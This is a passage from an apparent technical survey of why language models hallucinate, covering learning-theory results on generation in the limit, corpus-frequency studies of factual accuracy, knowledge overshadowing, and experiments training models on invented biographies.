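More examples don't necessarily identify the true rule. A 6 in the sample would eliminate two of the rules. But if the true rule is the powers of two, every further example is also an even number, so no amount of valid data can eliminate the even-number rule. Ordinary training text has much the same limitation, since it contains what people wrote and seldom labels what would have been false.

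### Generation in the limit

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model this problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from a list of candidates. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind. The list can be infinite but must be countable, so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary reveals the strings of $K$ one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal each one. After each string, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen. It can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on its outputs. It generates in the limit if, after some finite step, all its outputs belong to $K$.

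Mark Gold studied a harder version in 1967, in which the algorithm has to name $K$. He showed that this is impossible for many simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of languages.

The obvious method, keeping the first candidate that fits the sample until an example contradicts it, fails if the even numbers come first on the list and the truth is the powers of two, because no example ever rules out the even numbers. At step $t$, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm takes the first $t$ candidates and drops those that don't fit. It marks a remaining candidate as critical if it lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits, and it outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate. Suppose the list is even numbers, multiples of four, powers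 of two, in that order. After 4, 8 and 16, all three are critical and the output is 32. If the adversary then reveals 12, the powers of two drop out and the algorithm outputs 20, the next unseen multiple of four.

This works because only finitely many candidates come before $K$ on the list. Any of them that doesn't contain all of $K$ lacks at least one string in $K$. The adversary must eventually reveal that string, which rules the candidate out. After some step, all the surviving earlier candidates therefore contain $K$, which makes $K$ critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of $K$, so it is then safe to generate from the last critical one, although the algorithm never detects that it has reached this point.

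A number of examples fixed in advance is enough when the list of candidates is finite, but there may be no such number when the list is infinite, and with some lists the algorithm has to risk being wrong. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus an arbitrary finite set of extras. Every number seen so far could be an extra, so no unseen number is certain to be valid. The algorithm can only continue the gap between the two largest numbers it has seen, so after 4, 8 and 16 it guesses 24. That guess may be wrong, but because there are finitely many extras, the guesses eventually become right.

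The positive theorem requires a countable list of candidates, which excludes purely arbitrary facts. Suppose a source gives one birthday for each of an endless series of people, with no rule behind the dates. Every possible table of dates is a candidate, and there are uncountably many tables. If the dates are random, the program can only guess the birthdays of unseen people, even after a very long sample, so the theorem is compatible with the singleton bound.

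### Consistency and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that their algorithm starts out too broad and makes errors, then narrows its output, possibly to a very thin part of $K$. They asked whether an algorithm could avoid both problems. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that this is usually impossible for a large class of generators.

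In their version, the training set $S_n$ consists of $n$ independent draws from a distribution that gives every string in $K$ a positive probability and all other strings none. The support of the trained generator $G_n$, written $\text{supp}(G_n)$, is the set of strings it has any chance of producing. Consistency and breadth are then defined as follows:

$$\text{consistency:}\quad \Pr[\text{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

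$$\text{breadth:}\quad \Pr[\text{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

A consistent generator eventually produces only valid new strings, and a generator with breadth can eventually produce all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues use "mode collapse" to mean a failure of breadth. The term comes from research on image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture.

They prove that no generator achieves both consistency and breadth if two conditions hold. First, the list of candidates must be one for which naming $K$ in the limit is impossible. Second, a computation must be able to decide whether the generator can produce a given string. They prove that the second condition holds for any generator that writes one token at a time with a finite computation per token, which includes current language models. Consistency alone is achievable for every countable list, and the probability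 of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so this result can't be used to calculate the probability of failure for a particular corpus.

For example, suppose the candidate sets are "all integers from −1 upwards", "all integers from −2 upwards" and so on without end, plus "all integers". Valid output is easy, because after seeing 7 a program can output 8, 9 and 10. For breadth, it must also decide where the set ends at the bottom, if it ends at all. If it always stops at the lowest number seen so far, it will always miss infinitely many numbers when the set is "all integers". If at some point it decides that the set is "all integers", the sample so far also fits a set with a lower end, and any number it output below that end would then be invalid.

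The general proof works by contradiction. If a generator's support matched the unseen part of $K$ exactly, we could test whether a string belongs to $K$ by checking whether it is in the sample or the support. This test would turn the sample into a list of strings labelled valid or invalid. Gold showed that such labels are enough to identify $K$ within any countable collection of languages, which contradicts the first condition.

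For the same reason, both goals become achievable if the training data includes labelled invalid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The support is limited, because the theorem's labelled data eventually covers every invalid string, while human raters label only a tiny sample. The impossibility result does not apply to the three rules for 4, 8 and 16, even without labels, because a model can always name $K$ from a finite list.

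The definitions are also very strict. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution could in principle output any string. By these definitions, such a model already has breadth and lacks consistency, even if it produces a false string only once in a trillion outputs. The theorem is more informative about systems that discard unlikely tokens, but even for those it doesn't establish how often errors occur.

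*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently studied a similar requirement, which it calls exhaustive generation. Kalavasis and colleagues credit Charikar and Pabbaraju with finding a list of candidates for which no generator of any kind can achieve both goals.

### Partial breadth and permitted errors

Later work examines how much breadth is possible if a generator doesn't have to cover everything. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes results by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, who put all strings in a fixed order and measure the share of the first $n$ strings of $K$ that the algorithm ever outputs, as $n$ grows. One of their algorithms guarantees a share of at least one half for every countable list while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary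 can reveal the other half first. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because Kalavasis and colleagues require the generator to be able to produce all the unseen strings at one time, whereas here half of $K$ is enough and the count covers everything the algorithm outputs over the whole game.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that the $i$-th string of $K$ counts only if the algorithm outputs it by step $D(i)$. On some lists, the adversary can then hold any generator that eventually stops making errors to a share of zero, whatever the deadlines. It does this by revealing strings from a small subset of $K$ for a very long time. That subset might be the whole language, so a generator that avoids all errors has to stay inside it while the deadlines for all other strings pass. A generator that may keep making errors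 at a rate that shrinks towards zero can recover a share of one half, provided that $D(i)$ grows faster than any fixed multiple of $i$. Ganju and colleagues also remark that theories predicting a collapse to a tiny part of the language are perhaps increasingly inconsistent with how real models behave.

Panigrahi and colleagues study lists too large to number. For every rate $\beta$ above zero and up to 1, they construct a list on which the lowest share of wrong outputs an algorithm can achieve in the long run is $\beta$. On another list, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. These rates come from lists constructed for the proofs, and there is no reason to think that English text resembles one list more than another.

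### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach an even stronger-sounding conclusion from the theory of computation. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model, at every stage of its training, is a computable function that returns an output for every input string.
2. Every input $s$ has exactly one correct output $f(s)$, and $f$ is also computable.
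3. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of training, its output differs from $f(s)$ for at least one input.
4. A program can list all the models under consideration, including all their training stages. This holds for models whose running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, which Xu and colleagues say includes all current ones.

They then construct $f$ to contradict the models. The table shows the method for three models with invented answers.

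| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **red** | red | green |
| Model 1 | blue | **green** | green |
| Model 2 | blue | red | **blue** |
| "Correct" answer $f$ | blue | red | green |

The correct answer to each input differs from the bold answer above it, so every model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors by making $f$ at input $i$ differ from the answers of all models from 0 to $i$. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input. The same argument works for a list containing only one model and its training stages, so every computable model errs infinitely often on some computable $f$.

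The proof is valid, but the inference from it to the real world is weak. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too. But $f$ was designed to disagree with the model, and nothing shows that the questions people ask have answers of this kind. Also, for any fixed computable $f$, some program gets every answer right, namely one that computes $f$. The theorem implies only that this program would fail on some other $f$. Kalavasis and colleagues object that the definition requires a model to identify its target function exactly, which makes impossibility much easier to prove.

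The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary questions. Its conclusion holds whether $f$ disagrees with the model on every input or only on inputs longer than a million characters. There are infinitely many inputs that long, but hardly anyone would type one. Suzuki, He and colleagues make this kind of objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They add in the subtitle that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the problems of language models in practice.

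The third premise also conflicts with the usual meaning of hallucination. The response "I don't know" differs from $f(s)$ whenever $f(s)$ is an actual answer, so the definition counts it as a hallucination. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues say a model that never answers never hallucinates.

Their result is more informative about specific hard tasks, where $f$ is fixed in advance. One such task is to list every string of length $n$ made from two characters. There are $2^n$ such strings, more than $10^{15}$ for $n = 50$, so no model with polynomial running time can complete the task for large $n$. A model that presents an incomplete list as complete is hallucinating, but more training text wouldn't fix this. The general proof also holds for any training data, so it isn't evidence that gaps in the data cause false answers.

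### The coverage ratio

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, combine a version of this argument with a claim about training data. (Their proof that every model fails infinitely often has a slip. It picks the model to contradict at input $k$ by computing $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it guarantees only one error per model. The construction by Xu and colleagues avoids this.) The coverage ratio that Mohsin and colleagues propose is the number of facts in the training data divided by the number of facts in the world:

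$$\rho = \frac{|F_{\text{corpus}}|}{|F_{\text{world}}|}$$

$F_{\text{world}}$ contains every fact about the world, and $F_{\text{corpus}}$ contains those in the training data. For a finite corpus, the ratio of corpus facts to world facts tends to zero as world knowledge grows. They also claim, without proof, that a model is much more likely to be wrong about a fact outside the corpus than about one inside it.

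The limit itself is simple arithmetic, since the numerator stays fixed and the denominator grows. It says little about errors, because the ratio counts a fact that nobody ever asks about as much as the capital of France. Mohsin and colleagues themselves define hallucination risk as the probability of a wrong answer to a query drawn from some distribution, and the coverage ratio leaves that distribution out. If $q(x)$ is the share of questions that concern fact $x$, the relevant quantity is

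$$C_q = \sum_{x \in F_{\text{corpus}}} q(x), \qquad \text{error rate} = C_q\,e_{\text{in}} + (1-C_q)\,e_{\text{out}}$$

where $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on questions about facts inside and outside the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains the million facts that people ask about most. The table compares the coverage ratio with $C_q$ for two invented patterns of demand. The number of questions about the $r$-th most popular fact is proportional to $1/r$ in the first pattern and $1/r^2$ in the second.

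| Facts in the world | Coverage ratio | $C_q$ with demand $1/r$ | $C_q$ with demand $1/r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 68% | over 99.99% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 51% | over 99.99% |

If there are a billion facts and people ask about all of them equally often, a model that is wrong about 2% of covered facts and 90% of the others would get about 90% of questions wrong. It would get about 31% wrong with $1/r$ demand and 2% with $1/r^2$ demand. $C_q$ eventually tends to zero with $1/r$ demand, though extremely slowly, but never does with $1/r^2$ demand. The example is optimistic because it assumes that the corpus contains exactly the facts people want, when they also ask about things like last week's news.

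The ratio also does not account for generalisation. There are infinitely many true sums, so if each one counts as a fact, the coverage ratio for addition is zero for any corpus. A model that has learned to add would still answer them all correctly.

For arbitrary facts, the ratio matters when each fact is asked about almost equally often. A company that uses a model to write a short biography of everyone in a national register asks about each person once, however obscure. If the corpus covers 1% of those people, $C_q$ is also 1%, and the model has to abstain on nearly all the others, or look them up, to avoid inventing details.

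## Corpus counts: do models err more on what they rarely read?

The theorems of the last two sections predict errors from what a corpus leaves out, but they don't use data from any actual corpus. The developers of BLOOM, GPT-Neo, RedPajama-INCITE and OLMo published the text their models trained on, so anyone with enough computing power can count how much of it is relevant to a question and check whether the model answers correctly.

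### Three ways to count

A corpus has no index of facts, so researchers count something easier and hope that it tracks the facts.

One method counts how often people, places and things appear in the text. A program called an entity linker finds names and matches each to a catalogue entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

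They call these relevant documents, but a document can mention both without saying that he was born there. When they read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant the linker had failed. Their results therefore apply to rare facts, not to facts missing from the corpus. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts only sentences that contain both entities, and accepts aliases such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes".

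A much easier method is to look up how many people read about the subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This works even for models such as GPT-3, whose corpus is secret. However, page views measure what people read rather than what they write, and every fact about a subject gets the same score, so a singer's nationality and the name of her first school would count as equally well covered.

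The third method searches for exact sequences of words using an index called a suffix array. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there.

| Row | Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| 2 | mat | 6 |
| 3 | on the mat | 4 |
| 4 | sat on the mat | 3 |
| 5 | the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
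| 6 | the mat | 5 |

All occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other. "The" fills rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice, and "the mat" fills only row 6. To find where such a block of rows starts, a program looks at the middle row, discards the half that can't contain the start, and repeats. In a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The counts are exact, but they include only occurrences with identical wording.

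The counts are extremely uneven whichever method researchers use. In the 3.6-billion-token corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), about 993,000 entities have a count of one, and only about 13,000 have a count above 1,000.

### What the first counts found

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. The same trend appeared with GPT-Neo models and on a second question set, Natural Questions. Answers had to match a listed answer exactly, so some of those marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently.

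The number of documents that mention a question's subject and answer together matters more than how often either appears. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both, counting documents about only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy. For example, a corpus with many documents about Dante doesn't help much with a fact about him that few of them mention.

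One likely reason models err more on facts they rarely read is that each occurrence of a fact adjusts the network slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that rare facts produce few such adjustments, which later training on more common material can overwrite.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with human raters who could read the background text, and the raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern when its prompt included the paragraph containing the answer. Rare facts are therefore no harder to find in a text, but they could still be harder to memorise, for example because the names are long and unusual.

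Mallen and colleagues built a question set, PopQA, because existing sets mostly ask about popular subjects. They took about 14,000 facts of 16 types from the database Wikidata and turned them into questions using fixed templates. They tested ten models and measured the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly. The correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, ranged from about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3.

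The two studies disagree about size. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly learn more about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but the gains were so slow that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters. That is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the number is best read as "not by this route". (Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller.)

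Models can answer some questions about unpopular subjects correctly without remembering the fact. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that always answers "red" to questions about colour will sometimes be right. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy was high on questions about countries and sports, and that popularity had little effect on it. Facts that can be guessed this way are not arbitrary in the sense of the singleton theorem.

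### Newer models with open corpora

The models in those studies are several generations old, but the gap persists in newer ones. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on four-option multiple-choice questions. One group of questions was about frequent entities, and the other about entities whose names appear exactly once in the training corpus.

| Parameters | Accuracy, frequent | Accuracy, seen once | Known, frequent | Known, seen once |
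|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 82% | 38% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 84% | 48% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 90% | 58% |

The last two columns roughly correct for guessing. If a model has learned a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. The resulting estimates of $k$ are probably too high, because some wrong options are easy to rule out.

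Larger model size helped more with rare entities here (15 percentage points) than with frequent ones (6 points). This doesn't necessarily contradict the PopQA results, because PopQA required models to produce the answer rather than recognise it.

If a name appears only once, a given fact about it can appear at most once, so these questions come close to the singletons of the theory. The theorem's lower bound comes from facts that are missing altogether, so OLMo 2's errors on singletons add to it. But Ye and colleagues searched for exact strings, so an entity counted as "seen once" may also appear under another name.

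*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a much stronger relationship for an OLMo model that had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93 across languages.

This is less of a jump from PopQA's 0.4 than it seems, because PopQA's figure correlates popularity with individual right and wrong answers, which vary a lot even if the chance of a correct answer depends only on frequency. Suppose that questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of the document count, and that the chance of a correct answer rises in a straight line from 25% to 55%, roughly as it did for BLOOM. The correlation between log count and that chance is then exactly 1, but the correlation with individual answers is only 0.18.

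### Exact wording as a warning sign

Entity counts don't suit every question. For example, "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?" depends on a phrase rather than an entity. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted word sequences to test whether the counts could help flag hallucinations. They built a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama-INCITE's training data (excluding books, for copyright reasons). They then tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require recalling facts from memory, and on CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

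Under their strict criterion, a hallucination is any answer that doesn't exactly match a reference answer. A looser criterion counts only answers that share too little wording with every reference. For each question, they counted how often every run of one to five tokens appears in the corpus and averaged the counts.

They scored each count by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. Question counts reached about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They had no measurable relationship with correctness on CoQA, as expected, since the passage supplies what the model needs. The model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer, predicted correctness better than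 any count.

The pattern was different for the frequency of the answer itself. On the two memory sets, very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or templated text. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be real names, and more frequent ones were more often correct. On CoQA, an answer's frequency was a strong sign of correctness under the strict criterion but a noticeably weaker one under the looser one.

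Zhang and colleagues next tested whether counts add information beyond confidence. They trained small decision trees, which classify an answer through a short series of yes-or-no cut-offs, on equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, so blind guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for three-level trees using average raw counts, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Questions | Model | Criterion | Confidence only | Confidence and counts |
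|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7B | strict | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| CoQA | 7B | strict | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |
| NQ-Open | 7B | strict | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
| NQ-Open | 7B | looser | 50.1% ± 4.5 | 61.0% ± 3.7 |
| NQ-Open | 3B | looser | 60.2% ± 3.2 | 55.1% ± 3.7 |

The 14-point gain on NQ-Open is fragile. It shrinks to about 8 points when compared with a single cut-off on confidence, which scores 64.2%, and a small neural network gained only 4 points from the counts. All the strict NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, as they would be if each of the five test sets held just 33 answers. In that case, one answer would change a run's accuracy by three points. With the 3B model, adding the counts made the tree worse.

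The counts also detect some errors that don't come from missing knowledge. In one NQ-Open tree, a cut-off on the predictability of the answer's token pairs isolated 57 hallucinations. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the whole answer is "Q:", copied from the format of the prompt. Catching these failures is useful, but they are unrelated to whether the corpus covered the subject of the question, such as the Tower of London.

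In NQ-Open questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences appear nowhere in the corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. One missing sequence, from CoQA, is "Asked king to send him." These counts may be the most useful result for the idea of out-of-distribution inputs, because they show that new wording is normal even in plain English questions.

### Why entity counts and word counts disagree

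An AUROC of 0.6 and an accuracy that more than doubles can describe the same data, although the AUROC sounds much weaker. The straight line from 25% to 55% assumed above gives an AUROC of 0.60. The two kinds of study therefore disagree less than their main figures suggest, because document counts can separate groups of questions well and still be a weak predictor of whether a single answer is correct.

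There are still good reasons to expect word counts to do worse, mainly that rewording a question would change its score even though the fact stays the same. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a question asking which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. In the corpus, the three tokens that make up "Manifesto" occur about 1.6 million times, "for the Communist" about 56,000 times and "Published on Feb" about 13,000 times. The average of these counts comes almost entirely from "Manifesto", and none of them measures how often a text names Marx and Engels as the authors.

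Even searches for meaningful phrases can miss reworded text. The team had GPT-4o write key phrases for each question, and 55% of those for NQ-Open were absent from the corpus. One was "Completion of tower of london", though plenty of text surely describes when the Tower was finished. An entity linker handles such rewording better, but it finds nothing to count in a question about a quotation.

Question difficulty can also confound the relationship between corpus counts and errors. Long or awkward questions contain more rare word sequences, and they may be harder to answer for reasons unrelated to coverage, so a low corpus count could be a sign of a confusing question.

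Popularity affects both methods. A popular subject appears in more documents, but those documents also describe it in more ways and mention more related facts from which a model can guess, and people ask different kinds of question about it. Any of these could raise accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that repetition alone does. Popularity also makes corpora resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. It is therefore reasonable to estimate coverage in an undisclosed corpus from an open one. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tries this for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using counts from OLMo's corpus, Dolma. The resemblance also means that adding another large collection of web text would probably do little for facts that are rare in the first.

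### When a common association displaces a rarer one

The frequent wrong answers suggest that a model's errors depend on what else the corpus contains, as well as on how often it states the fact. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. If a prompt sets several conditions, the one with more common associations can determine the answer while the model ignores another. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, evidently because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

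The same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). They trained models on artificial statements in pairs of sets, all of them true by construction. The statements in both sets share most of their tokens, but each also has a distinctive part. The larger set, with $m$ statements, leads to answer $Y_a$, and the smaller, with $n$ statements, leads to $Y_b$. The hallucination of interest is giving $Y_a$ when the prompt contains the distinctive part $x_b$ that calls for $Y_b$. They divide its probability by the probability of giving $Y_a$ when that is correct:

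$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid \text{shared text with } x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid \text{shared text with } x_a)}$$

If $R$ is 1, the model ignores the distinctive part completely. For ratios $P = m/n$ from 2 to 100, they found

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises $R$ by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since the logarithm grows without bound. $R$ grew in the same way with the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive part, and with the size of the model. The last result fits what Stringli and colleagues found with redefined constants.

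When the group fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, the fitted curves predicted the hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8%. In one of these tasks, however, five unrelated events have the answer "Dubai" and one has the answer "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" every time has learned the most common answer in a very small training set. It is less clear whether the same process explains a web-trained model's confusion over North Korean singers.

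The evidence from a real corpus is thin. Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B five prompts and compared its answers with counts from Dolma. When asked for outstanding male nurses, for example, the model named soccer players. They report 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, probably because their search was too narrow, since Dolma almost certainly mentions some women in the field. Five failures without a comparison group can't show how well the ratios between counts predict errors. One case does illustrate that rarity isn't the only cause. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model named Albert Einstein, although neither the plain nor the negated condition was rare, with counts of 11,365 and 7,265.

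Models sometimes err even when the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", the model answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment. Malek and colleagues' edited puzzles produced the same kind of error.

Better evidence that such errors aren't simply gaps comes from a change in how the program picks tokens. The method, called CoDA, runs the prompt twice, once in full ($X$) and once with a suspect word masked ($X'$), and scores each plausible next token $y$ by

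$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full prompt gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.50 and a real singer 0.10, and that masking the word "singer" changes these to 0.60 and 0.01. The singer's probability is ten times higher with the word than without it, while Kim's is slightly lower, so the singer now ranks first. On a set of prompts that ask for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, CoDA raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 28.8% to 41.9% without further training. For these prompts at least, the model didn't need more training text to produce the right answer, but more than half of its answers remained wrong.

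### What removing documents adds

The corpus-count findings above are all correlations. To test whether the documents themselves affect accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They then took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest.

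The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, because both models answered the same questions. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that losing coverage causes errors.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deleting the documents. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues respond by reporting only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but they needed to compare these with questions whose documents they had kept to show how much of the drop was general. The deleted documents also contained many other facts about the same people and places, so the model lost related clues along with the fact itself.

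Deletion made little difference for questions with few relevant documents, because the first model already answered them badly. The experiment therefore shows that removing documents about well-covered facts causes errors, but it does not show how many documents a model needs to learn a rare fact.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more precise intervention, which edits selected training documents and then retrains OLMo 2 from a saved checkpoint with the data in its original order. One case study changes how often two terms appear together and tests whether the model still learns the fact that links them. Editing can leave the amount of training unchanged, whereas deletion on the scale of C4 changed it. Both approaches depend on finding the right documents in natural text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on invented facts and choosing how often each one appears.

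## Training experiments: how facts are learned, missed and invented

Researchers who count mentions in web text can never be sure what a model's training data contained about a subject. If they write the training text themselves, usually as short biographies of invented people, they know every fact in it, how often it occurs and how it is worded. They can also pick each fact at random, so that it can't be inferred from the rest of the text, and leave some people out entirely.

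Data about invented people avoids the main weakness of corpus counts, which is that popular and obscure subjects differ in more than frequency. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of 128,000 invented people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. Everyone had the same six kinds of attribute, such as a birth date and an employer. By the end of training, the model was confident and correct about the frequent group but got only about 50% of the attributes right for the others. The facts about both groups are equally hard, so the gap must come from frequency.

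### Varying the share of facts seen once

To test the singleton theorem, Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate directly. They drew six-part statements about films from Pareto distributions, in which a few items can account for many of the draws. By changing how uneven the draws were, they could produce a corpus made almost entirely of repeats or almost entirely of singletons. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements and had them generate 10,000 more.

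As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, and miscalibration lowers the minimum share of false statements that the theory predicts.

A bigram model is a rather crude test, though, because it also makes errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. If two films share a director, the model can start with the first film, reach the director's name and continue with the details of the second, because it predicts each token only from the one before it. Miao and Kearns also tested more capable models. They fine-tuned four transformers from the older T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to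 fewer false statements.

In their more surprising experiment, they deliberately repeated some of the training examples. For the bigram model, they added one count for every pair of items in a chosen subset of statements. This makes the model overconfident about that subset but doesn't change the number of distinct facts in the training data. Repeating 312 statements, about 6% of a corpus of 5,000, halved the false output in some cases. When they repeated every statement, the effect disappeared, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities the same.

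Showing T5-Small 5% of the examples ten times each in the last stage of training cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%, measured as the share of false statements among those it generates freely. Miao and Kearns also measured how often the model wrongly completed a prompt about a given person, and this barely changed. The model mostly drew more of its output from the facts it was most confident in, without having learned more facts. This lowers the error rate in free generation but does little for a user who asks about a particular person.

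The result also depends on the type of network. T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, while GPT-2, like most current assistants, has only the second part. In GPT-2, the same late repetition made hallucination worse, repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both ends had little or no effect. These results support the theoretical claim that false output can fall as miscalibration rises, but they are a weak basis for telling developers to stop removing duplicates.

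### Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) provide the clearest evidence that the variety of forms in which a fact appears matters, as well as how often it appears. They generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose each attribute independently at random, except the place of work, which was determined by the employer.

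They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same six questions about the other half. To pass, a model must learn what the questions mean from the first group and retrieve facts about the second group from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But a 124-million-parameter model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A 682-million-parameter model also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies while keeping the network and training settings the same.

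| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

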